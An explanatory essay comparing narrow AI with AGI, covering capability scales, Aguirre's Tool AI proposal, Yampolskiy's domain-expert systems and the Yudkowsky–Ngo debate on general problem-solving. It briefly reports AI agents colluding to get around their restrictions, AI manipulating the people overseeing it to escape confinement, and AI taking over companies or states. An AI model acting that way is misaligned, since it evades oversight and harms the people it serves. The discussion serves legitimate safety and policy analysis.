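# Whether narrow AI can be kept separate from artificial general intelligence

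## What makes an AI system narrow or general

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from specialised programs, such as software that checks X-rays or plays chess, to chatbots that can write a poem, repair a spreadsheet and explain a tax rule in one conversation. Some researchers and campaigners want companies to keep building specialised AI, for example to cure diseases, but not AI that can do every job. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out one detailed version of this proposal, which relies on legal caps on computing power. Whether such a split is possible depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "general" mean, and people use both words loosely.

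Narrow AI performs well in one field or task and cannot do unrelated work unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A chess engine may find moves that no human could have predicted, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks because its developers trained it on broad data, including text from across the internet and often images and sound. It can still be bad at most of those tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to meet a much higher standard, matching skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly the work people do with their heads rather than their hands. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, while a domain-specific superintelligence is far better in only one field.

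A proposal to build only narrow AI could rule out all general-purpose models or only AGI, and the difference is easy to overlook. People already use general-purpose models daily. A rule against these models would take them off the market, while a rule against AGI could leave them available. The goal "Build AI that cures diseases" is compatible with either rule.

People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found researchers on both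 sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, because he judges generality by breadth. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks today's machines still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading. Much of this dispute is about what the word means, since Agüera y Arcas could accept every weakness that Bach lists and still call the systems AGI.

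### Generality comes in degrees

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, provides the most widely used scale. It sorts AI systems in a grid, with rows for performance relative to people and two columns for breadth, narrow and general. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is classed as Superhuman and narrow. The paper listed no system as both Superhuman and general, a category it calls superintelligence.

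A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a few outstanding skills do not raise it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI. They were Competent at short essays and simple code, but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings are now out of date, but the grid is still useful. According to the paper, its "Competent AGI" cell is the best match for many older definitions of AGI.

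Sorting AI systems into only two categories, narrow and general, is too coarse for the question of whether the two can be kept separate. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) raised this objection and proposed six grades instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, also records the objection. A G.0 system has no ability at all. A G.1 system masters one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related task. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 several families that require different mental abilities, G.4 most human cognitive work, and G.5 all of it.

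An AI system can be limited to one subject, such as medicine, and still be very general. Under these grades, a program that finds tumours on one kind of scan would be a G.1, and a program that reads every kind of scan would be a G.2. An assistant that reads scans, summarises the research literature and discusses treatment with patients would already be a G.3, the grade that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to ChatGPT-3.5.

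Breadth can also be uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and bases its measure on the tests psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because a system could score 90% overall and still get zero for memory storage, which the paper compares to a form of amnesia, it recommends publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from DeepMind, likewise plots a system's standing on ten mental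 faculties against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

### Capability, generality and autonomy vary separately

Capability is how well a system does a task, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out steps without human direction.

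Definitions of AGI differ on whether they require autonomy. OpenAI's charter does, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Aguirre also requires it, reading the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at a high level in one system. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind rate autonomy separately from performance and generality, on a scale that runs from "AI as a Tool" to "AI as an Agent". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, lists the scale's explicitness as a strength, because anyone judging a claim about AGI can see exactly what part autonomy plays in it. Under the DeepMind scale, better models make higher autonomy possible, but designers still choose how much to grant, so a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone.

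Four systems show how a system can have a lot of one property and little of another. The letter grades in the table come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose autonomy scale runs from A.0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to A.5 (the system acts with no oversight). They did not grade AlphaFold, so its entries are based on their definitions.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
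| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Above the world's top scientists at its one task | One task (would be G.1) | Low: a researcher supplies each sequence and decides what to do with the result |
| Driverless car (Waymo) | High, within driving | The bundle of tasks that driving needs (G.2) | High: drives itself in certain circumstances (A.4) |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | Uneven: fair at short essays, unreliable on facts | Several unrelated fields (G.3) | Fairly low: a person starts each task and checks the output (A.2) |
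| Long-running software agent (early example: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | Uneven, with stronger reasoning than the chatbot | Several unrelated fields (G.3) | Intermediate: long sequences of actions, with human input on critical decisions (A.3) |

A narrow system can be highly autonomous. The driverless car is the most autonomous system in the table and one of the narrower ones. AlphaFold has the strongest claim to superhuman performance and the least independence. Morris and colleagues do place the use of AI for protein folding high on their autonomy scale, at a level where the AI drives the interaction, but that seems wrong for AlphaFold on its own, which does nothing except return a structure when someone gives it a sequence. The two language systems date from 2022 and 2024, and newer ones are far more capable but still uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,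 a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

A chatbot and a software agent can run on the same model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually by using other software. A chatbot becomes an agent largely through additions around the model, such as access to a browser, permission to run programs, and somewhere to keep notes. These additions can greatly change measured ability. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, for reasons like this. They concede that the result is odd, rather like concluding that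 a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This matters for efforts to keep AI narrow because a model that looks limited in one product may look much less limited in another.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

Nearly all modern AI, narrow or general, consists of neural networks, which are mathematical structures containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers run it on examples, score its output, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this a huge number of times. For an image recogniser, the score depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct label. The result is a narrow system because its training rewarded only labelling images.

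General-purpose models start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Some people have called language models narrow because this is a single task, but Aguirre argues convincingly that this is misleading. The documents come from many kinds of work, including proofs, computer code, legal arguments and case notes, and a network cannot predict all of them well without picking up some of the skill that went into them. Agüera y Arcas similarly calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes a much broader range of abilities possible for a system. (In people, these abilities can be separate from language, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their mathematics or chess intact.) Whether a model is narrow therefore depends on the range of skills its training task forces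 it to acquire, rather than on the task itself.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might fine-tune a general-purpose model on medical questions with answers that doctors have approved. The model then answers medical questions better and more readily, but fine-tuning began with weights that already held a broad range of other skills. Developers also refine models by reinforcement learning, in which people or other AI systems reward good answers. Because the rewards cover many kinds of requests, this tends to add breadth.

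Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Leading models in early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. By Aguirre's estimate, if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match that. More compute reliably improves a model's score on its training task and almost always brings new abilities, though nobody can predict exactly which. Compute doesn't directly measure how wide a range of tasks a model can do, since a developer could in principle use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a network that only folds proteins.

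### Where a separation can be made

People who talk about keeping AI narrow may have any of three separations in mind, and each comes undone in its own way.

A system can be narrow because of the model itself. AlphaFold cannot draft a contract, whatever input it receives, because nothing in its training taught it to. As with ordinary software, the makers of such a system may be surprised by individual results, but not by the range of things it does. Someone has to rebuild or retrain the system to widen that range.

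A system can instead be narrow because of what its provider allows. Suppose a company takes a general-purpose model, instructs it to answer only medical questions, blocks other requests and sells it as a medical assistant. Customers see a narrow product, but the model can still write code and draft contracts, and the company could restore those functions by changing its instructions. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and the restriction here affects only what it tends to do.

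Finally, an AI system can be narrow because of how people use it. A hospital might license an unrestricted model and use it only for discharge letters. The system is narrow in practice for as long as the hospital's policy holds, but any staff member with a login could use it for something else at any time.

Morris and colleagues rate systems by their potential, regardless of how they are deployed, so on their scale the medical assistant and the hospital's letter-writer are both general. This is the right measure if the concern is which systems exist, but anyone concerned with what AI does in clinics or offices has reason to consider deployment too. People can reach wrong conclusions when they switch between potential and deployment without noticing. For example, someone might cite a successful medical chatbot as proof that the world can do without general models, although the chatbot runs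 on one.

The distinction between narrow and general AI raises three questions. The first, a technical one, is whether developers can build systems whose limits lie in the model itself but which are still strong enough to do what people want from AI, such as finding cures. The second is whether a separation would last once companies and countries could gain by dropping it. The third is whether keeping AI narrow would protect jobs. It might limit job losses, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect more general agents to be able to displace a wider portion of the workforce, but narrow systems can also replace workers. A driverless car, for example, needs no skill beyond driving to take over a taxi driver's work.

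## The case for building narrow systems instead of general ones

The leading advocates of narrow AI expect great things from the technology but think companies are taking an unnecessary risk to get them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, endorsed Aguirre's essay on its website, under the heading *We must not build AI to replace humans*. He argued that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it because they expect enormous benefits, and that they can have those benefits without it. The case for a ban on AGI depends mostly on the last claim. If it is true, a ban would sacrifice few benefits, and even someone who thinks the danger is modest could support one.

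The argument has two main versions. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He would forbid systems with one combination of properties but allow a good deal of general AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the first AI safety researchers, wants systems that each do one job.

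### Why Aguirre objects to a combination

Aguirre starts with how developers make AI. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a neural network learns to reach a goal. Its makers cannot reliably predict what it will do to get there, or find out by inspecting its weights. This is as true of a chess engine as of a chatbot, so an argument against general AI must also include a claim about what an unpredictable system could do.

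He considers autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means capability. He thinks people are so effective because they have all three, and that a machine with all three could replace a person outright. If a system lacks one, a person has to make up for it. A highly capable protein predictor needs a biologist to decide which proteins matter. A program that can answer hard questions on any subject, but does nothing else, needs a person to ask the questions and act on the answers. A system that will try any task on its own, but is not very capable, needs a person to step in when it gets stuck.

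Aguirre believes that superhuman systems could supplant whole companies and even nations, not just individual workers, because they could run hundreds of times faster than people and work together in far larger groups. They would also have every incentive to improve themselves further. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, would remove only part of the danger, because a handful of companies could still end up running much of the economy through their machines, and rival states might act to stop them. In a later essay, *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he similarly writes that a tool gives power to its user, but AI increasingly absorbs power as it becomes "more intelligent, general, and especially autonomous".

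### What he would allow

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) they have to a high degree. It considers systems with only one the least worrying, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program (capable). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and the chapter would allow them with major efforts to manage the risk. A driverless car is capable and autonomous but not general. GPT-4 was capable and general but not autonomous. A clumsy software agent that attempts any errand is general and autonomous but not very capable. The chapter would rule out only systems with all three, though it calls for enormous care with any that come close.

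Aguirre would still allow some general systems. He welcomes general "oracles", which answer questions but take no action, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. He would even accept a system that is both highly general and highly capable, provided that it consists of separate parts whose work people can follow and that no part is close to AGI. A hospital could keep a chatbot that discusses any branch of medicine and also helps its lawyers.

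The drawback of this tolerance is that whether a highly capable general system counts as AGI depends entirely on its autonomy, which a company can add without changing the model. The barrier between a strong chatbot and AGI may therefore lie mostly in the software around the model, which is far easier to change than the weights that separate a protein predictor from AGI.

Writing in March 2025, Aguirre also judged tools manageable only if they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time. The best systems have since become much more capable and more autonomous. Some products now on sale are probably closer to the combination he wanted to forbid than any tool he had in mind.

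### What he would build instead

Aguirre calls everything on the permitted side Tool AI. The tools he describes in *Keep the Future Human* include scientific models for researchers, software that traces where a piece of information came from, and personal assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of the provider's. He also wants the US government to fund a programme on the scale of Apollo to develop chips with built-in security, provably secure software, and AI for science. Companies would compete to make smaller systems better and more specialised instead of building ever bigger models.

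These tools must stay under what he calls meaningful human control, with people making the important decisions themselves. When a system does act alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do by stating the probability of failure and justifying that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the average time between failures. For AI, he hopes to get some guarantees from formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Developers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, but he admits that extending it to large neural networks is very ambitious. If read strictly, the requirement could keep many software agents off the market even though they pass his three-property test.

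He writes that by stopping there, "we may lose surprisingly little." People have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. Human experts can supply the rest. For better nuclear physics, he writes, "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" Emilia Javorsky, also of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument about cancer.

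Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and he calls the delay "a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone will still get the benefits if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, whereas rushing and failing may leave no second chance.

The "almost" covers everyone who would die of something that AGI might have cured in time. A rough calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on the level of risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. A 1% chance that AGI kills everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, or as many as occur in sixteen months. If AGI could end all death overnight, and if waiting removed the risk entirely, a 1% risk would justify a delay of only sixteen months, while a 20% risk would justify more than 25 years. AGI would not end all death overnight, and tools would prevent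 some of the same deaths, so the break-even delay is longer. Counting future generations would lengthen it enormously. Still, someone who thinks the danger is very low and the medical gains very high has a coherent reason to reject Aguirre's bargain.

### What he changed in 2026

In spring 2026 Aguirre published the essay series *A Better Path for AI*. The Future of Life Institute announced the series in its newsletter *Pope Leo XIV on AI* as a continuation of *Keep the Future Human* and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). By then the cause had spread well beyond AI researchers. The declaration's backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

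The new essays argue mainly against AI that replaces people. In a May podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), Aguirre described four races among AI companies: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, for the automation of their work, and for superintelligence. In 2025 he had treated addictive feeds as one of the risks of permitted tools, but he now groups them with superintelligence as something to avoid. This is a change of emphasis, since a companion chatbot that lonely people come to depend on may be far from AGI.

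He also became more specific about the alternative. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the episode, he wants "purpose-built" tools, limits on access to them, and guardrails outside the model, along with the liability and international cooperation he had already called for. "Purpose-built" sounds closer to narrow AI than his earlier formula did, but it could mean either that the model itself has to be narrow or that only the product built on it does.

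### Yampolskiy's domain experts

In his writing on whether people can control AI, Yampolskiy has argued that most conceivable benefits are available from "domain expert" AI, without AGI. He counts a system as a domain expert if nobody can switch it to a different field without redesigning it, which is much the same as the definition of narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, cannot learn to sort mail from demonstrations, whereas an average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after a little teaching.

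Yampolskiy now makes the case more urgently. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) on 1 September that it had taken him almost a decade to conclude that nobody could control a superintelligence. He compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because a "perpetual safety machine" would have to run forever without a mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever tried to hack it. He therefore wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and considers a pause insufficient. His position is stricter than that of Aguirre, who would let humanity build more powerful systems later if it learned to do so safely.

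The comparison with perpetual motion overstates the case. It is very plausible that no complex software will run forever without an error. But for disaster to follow, a single error by a superintelligence would also have to be beyond repair. Yampolskiy thinks it would be, because people keep one another in check by being roughly equal in power, and a superintelligence would end that equality. A reader can find this likely without treating it as a law of nature, and the case for narrow AI does not depend on its being certain.

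Yampolskiy wants developers to stop training on all available data in pursuit of general superintelligence and instead train advanced models that each solve one specific problem. Protein folding is his standard example: "It folds proteins. That's all it does." A human scientist then uses the model to look for cures. Yampolskiy is happy for such a system to be superhuman at its task. He had already urged a move to narrow AI in April on another podcast, Triggernometry (2026).

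A ban on general superintelligence would allow today's chatbots, but the recipe's rule against training on all the data would rule out most of their successors and perhaps the chatbots themselves. Yampolskiy's switching test checks whether a system can leave its field but doesn't limit how wide that field may be, so an assistant that covered all of medicine and nothing else would pass.

The claim about benefits is also harder for Yampolskiy to defend than for Aguirre. Aguirre observes that an AI system can usually learn to reach a goal if people can define the goal clearly or measure success. Folding proteins and winning at Go meet that condition, but tutoring a struggling pupil and judging which of twenty research ideas deserves a year's work do not. Aguirre can leave such tasks to a supervised general model. Yampolskiy has to show that narrow systems could do them or that they make up a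 small part of what people want from AI. He has listed good examples of narrow systems but has not estimated how much of what people want such systems could provide.

He seems to have changed his mind about whether restraint is feasible. He once thought it desirable to give up or delay AGI but doubted that anyone could do it. In September, when the host of The Great Simplification asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, he replied, "Not doing things is very easy." But he added that no company gains by stopping alone, and that the United States and China would have to press their leading laboratories to stop together.

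### How much safety narrowness buys

Advocates give several reasons for thinking that narrow AI is safer. The best is that a narrow system lacks most dangerous skills. A protein predictor cannot write a fraudulent email, break into a computer, or manipulate the people who run it. Yampolskiy expects attempts to confine an advanced AI to fail eventually, because anyone who studies its output gives it a chance to manipulate them. A system that outputs only the positions of atoms has no such opportunity, and changing its instructions will not create one.

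The skills that remain can still be dangerous. A biological design model that proposes a protein to block a virus might also help someone design a toxin, because both tasks use the same knowledge of how molecules behave. A specialist model would leave its user to make and deliver whatever it designed, while a general assistant could also explain the laboratory work. Narrowness may therefore give some protection against amateurs, but it would give much less against a trained chemist.

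Some narrow systems already do harm. *Keep the Future Human* classes image and speech generators as relatively narrow, and Aguirre lists scams and non-consensual deepfakes among the dangers that Tool AI would bring. He includes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies tune to keep people from logging off. He also expects tools to displace many workers, though fewer than AGI would.

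Narrow systems are also easier to check. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that schedules flights. Its makers can list the ways it might go wrong, such as scheduling a departure after the date the traveller needs to arrive, and test for each. He said on The Great Simplification that nobody can write such a list for a system that does original science, because nobody knows in advance what it will invent.

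This is right about flight schedulers, but it counts against some of the narrow systems Aguirre most wants. A model that invents new drugs does original science too, even if it does nothing else. Its makers can say what they are looking for, a molecule that works and does not poison the patient, which is a real advantage over a system whose output could be anything. But they still have to find out by experiment whether a given molecule qualifies. Giving a network a narrow job also doesn't make its weights easier to read, and Aguirre notes that specialised systems can have odd weaknesses at the edges of their training, which an opponent may exploit. A formal proof would help only with the property it covers, so a proof that the off switch works would not show whether a molecule has side effects.

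Advocates also argue that narrow tools have less ability to act in the world. Yampolskiy cites an incident revealed in summer 2026 in which, by his account, thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to get around their restrictions. A protein predictor could not do that, partly because it has little autonomy. A driverless car is also narrow, but it acts in the world all day and weighs a tonne or two. A rule about autonomy would therefore do more good than a rule about breadth if the aim is to limit AI's ability to act in the world.

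Narrowness helps keep autonomy low in one respect. A chatbot with a browser can start running errands, but a protein predictor with a browser can still only predict proteins. This protection weakens if general agents also exist, because someone could connect the predictor to an agent, which could then use it as a tool and gain a skill it lacked.

Aguirre accepts much of this. He calls Tool AI "not inherently unsafe", a weaker claim than calling it safe, and likens it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A chainsaw can take off a leg, but it has no plans of its own, and people have long experience of managing dangerous equipment. Asked whether people can manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". He himself raises the example of chemical weapons. Today a malicious person would have to hire a team of chemists and persuade them to commit a crime, whereas an AI system could supply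 the same skill and do whatever it was told. He proposes controlling who can use such systems and restricting the public release of the most dangerous ones, as governments do with the details of nuclear weapons, because anyone who can download and modify a model can probably strip out its safeguards.

That reply answers the worry about losing control well, since a narrow system, like the chainsaw, will not resist being switched off. It is less convincing about misuse, because model files are easy to copy and share, and one careless release would be permanent. Aguirre falls back on the argument that more powerful AI would hardly help, unless people put it in charge and hoped for the best. This dismisses the benefits too quickly. A stronger system might help defenders, for instance by designing vaccines faster, although it would also give attackers new abilities.

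Yampolskiy prefers narrow AI, but his broadest rule is that nobody should create something they cannot control or something capable of killing large numbers of people. He would apply this rule to risky experiments on viruses as well as to AI. A model that could design a pandemic virus would break it even if the model could do nothing else.

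## The case that strong performance requires general ability

Russell's claim that people can have the benefits of AGI without building it depends on narrow systems becoming good enough at hard tasks such as finding cures. Some writers doubt that they can, including some who don't want AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AGI to end in catastrophe on humanity's present course, and he thinks an AI capable of the hardest science would be dangerously close to AGI. If he is right, narrow AI will either deliver fewer of those benefits or carry more risk than Aguirre and Yampolskiy hope.

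### Knowing what to leave alone

Suppose someone asks an AI system to cure a disease without harming anything important. No physical measurement can identify which things are important. The person probably doesn't care if the price of sugar changes slightly, cares a great deal if the treatment leaves patients sterile, and may never have thought about either. A system can follow the request only if it has a good idea of what people value, which requires knowledge of far more than medicine.

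The classic illustration is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that makes whatever outcome its owner specifies more probable. The owner, who uses a wheelchair, wants to save their mother from a burning building and asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The owner could have specified that she must be alive, and then unhurt, but each correction leaves other terrible outcomes open. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

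The same essay mentions genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, which resemble what advocates of narrow AI have in mind. AlphaFold, for example, cannot take physical actions such as blowing up a gas main. Researchers also don't have to give a narrow system the whole request. They can break it into questions with measurable answers, such as whether a molecule sticks to a certain protein or stops heart cells from beating in a dish. "The heart stopped" is a crude definition of death, but a program that only proposes molecules has few ways to exploit it. People still decide which questions to ask and whether to start a trial.

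This is a good objection, but someone still has to break the request down, and a list of tests covers only the harms somebody thought of. A program that searches billions of molecules for any that pass a test will also find some that pass for the wrong reason. Drug researchers already deal with this problem through animal studies and clinical trials, which are slow. Narrow systems can therefore contribute a lot without understanding human values, but they can't do the whole job.

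Large language models have since changed the argument. They are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, and they usually interpret a request for a cure as ruling out treatments that kill the patient. A model may still not act on that interpretation, so Yudkowsky's worry about safety remains. But a developer who wants AI to handle vague requests can now easily get it by starting from a general-purpose model.

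If the specification argument is right, narrow systems will do well at steps where someone can write down a test for success, but people or general models will still be needed where the goal is vague, such as when deciding which side effects are worth tolerating. A system trained only in biology that handled open-ended requests sensibly would be evidence against the argument.

### One kind of search for many problems

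Yudkowsky also has an argument about problem-solving itself, which he debated in a long online chat with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in September 2021. In their discussion, solving a hard problem means searching through possible actions, predicting the result of each, and scoring the results. In symbols, the solver looks for an action *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high, where *R* predicts the result of *x* and *S* scores it. Engineers designing engines, mathematicians looking for useful intermediate steps, and generals planning campaigns all do this. The contents of *R* and *S* depend on the field, but much of the skill of searching well may be the same across fields.

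Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a system that drives red cars. Even if its developers never showed it a blue car, it would be very close to being able to drive one, because the two tasks have so much in common. They could train it to refuse blue cars, but they couldn't make it excellent at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky thinks science and taking over the world also have more in common than people realise, though he admitted he had repeatedly failed to explain exactly what they share.

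Yudkowsky drew his evidence mostly from people. Human brains have a region for vision but no "Car Design Cortex", and brains that evolved to chip handaxes and deal with other people can also prove theorems. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, with little carrying over. GPT-3's training carried over more, with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued it would.

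Ngo thought the human comparison was misleading. Evolution trained people constantly to survive and compete but hardly trained them for science. A network trained on science would face the opposite pressures, so it could become an excellent scientist while staying poor at pursuing goals in the world. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without showing much sign of goals. Ngo also suspected that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together, which is the opposite of the bias Yudkowsky saw. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

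GPT-3 did little to change Yudkowsky's view, because he thought it had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns. Ngo replied that a system could have a limited ability to plan, depending on its training. For example, an AI might analyse experiments brilliantly for a few days and then lose track of its work, because its training had not rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered that the underlying machinery matters more than the amount of ability. In his analogy, making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not be much easier than making a hundred million. Software agents now work for much longer than the language models of 2021 could, but developers trained them to do so, which leaves open whether the skill would have appeared without that training.

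The two were closer on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought a system might prove theorems at a superhuman level through memory and fast search, without becoming an agent. He considered science harder because people have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to distinguish between them. Analysing data that someone else collected falls somewhere in between.

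AlphaFold belongs in that middle ground because it learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold lacked both the concepts needed to invent molecular machines and the machinery to come up with them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to find ever cleverer ways of using narrow systems, such as training one to produce simulated data for another. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help where data are scarce, because the system producing the simulations would need the missing data too. His objection seems right when real measurements are the only source of information, but it is less convincing where scientists know the underlying physics and can calculate examples, even slowly.

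Yudkowsky was asking about AI that could do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. He dismissed weaker systems because they couldn't do this, saying that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock." Aguirre and Yampolskiy leave that task to laws and treaties. Their narrow systems need only be good at things like finding drugs, so Yudkowsky could be right about world-saving AI and they could still get most of what they want. But he added that profitable tasks in general looked more dangerous to him than proving theorems.

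In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding had each been mastered by a system far less general than people had expected. He thought this pattern would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became powerful enough to end the world. He found it harder to imagine one designing tiny machines that proteins could build.

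MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. They produced about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that work on computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof the next day. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered if superintelligence was beginning. Ngo and Yudkowsky had both expected AI to succeed at mathematics early, so neither would have had to draw that conclusion.

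Ngo had predicted that mathematics, like Go, "can be done shallowly". Claude is a general-purpose model, and Alpöge guided its search, so the proof is not an example of a narrow system doing mathematics at the highest level. The proof fits Yudkowsky's view slightly better, because Claude has many skills besides mathematics. But Anthropic was building general models anyway, and nobody knows whether a system trained only on mathematics could have done the same.

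Experiments on narrow training could provide better evidence. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a developer who pushes a system hard enough on one difficult science will get skills that nobody intended, and that systems without those skills will stall when the work requires new concepts. A system that framed its own questions in one science, made major discoveries there and remained very bad at everything else would be strong evidence for Ngo's view.

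### General methods without general systems

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that researchers often built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing overtook them. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use more of it keeps improving. Sutton singled out search and learning as two such methods.

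Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, programs won at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

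Sutton's examples are all systems for a single field, and his word "general" describes their methods, so his lesson doesn't imply that general systems will overtake specialists. AlphaFold, for example, is narrow but uses the same broad kind of learning as a chatbot. It isn't a pure example of his lesson, since its designers gave it a more elaborate structure than GPT-3's. If Sutton is right, a simpler protein predictor using more computing power should eventually outperform it, but that predictor could be just as narrow.

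One can extend Sutton's lesson by treating the boundary of a field as one more piece of human knowledge that designers impose on a system. A developer who trains a model only on biology assumes that computer code and legal arguments would not improve it. But the model might learn general habits of reasoning from them, and a learning method given everything might find connections the developer would have missed. Broad training also supplies far more data. GPT-3's success makes this extension of the lesson plausible, but it goes beyond Sutton's historical cases.

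Cheaper computing helps specialized systems too. A laboratory with a bigger budget can train a bigger biology model, or run more simulations to train it on. A Go program can play itself as often as its owners can afford, so it would gain little or nothing from training on case law. Broad training should help most in fields with little data of their own and least where a simulator or a cheap measurement can supply more.

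A fair test would train two systems with the same total computing, one on a single field and the other on everything, and compare them on the specialist's task. If the broad system did better, and its lead grew as both received more computing, Sutton's lesson about general methods would also apply to general systems. If the specialist kept up, his essay would give no reason to build general AI.

### Tools that choose for themselves

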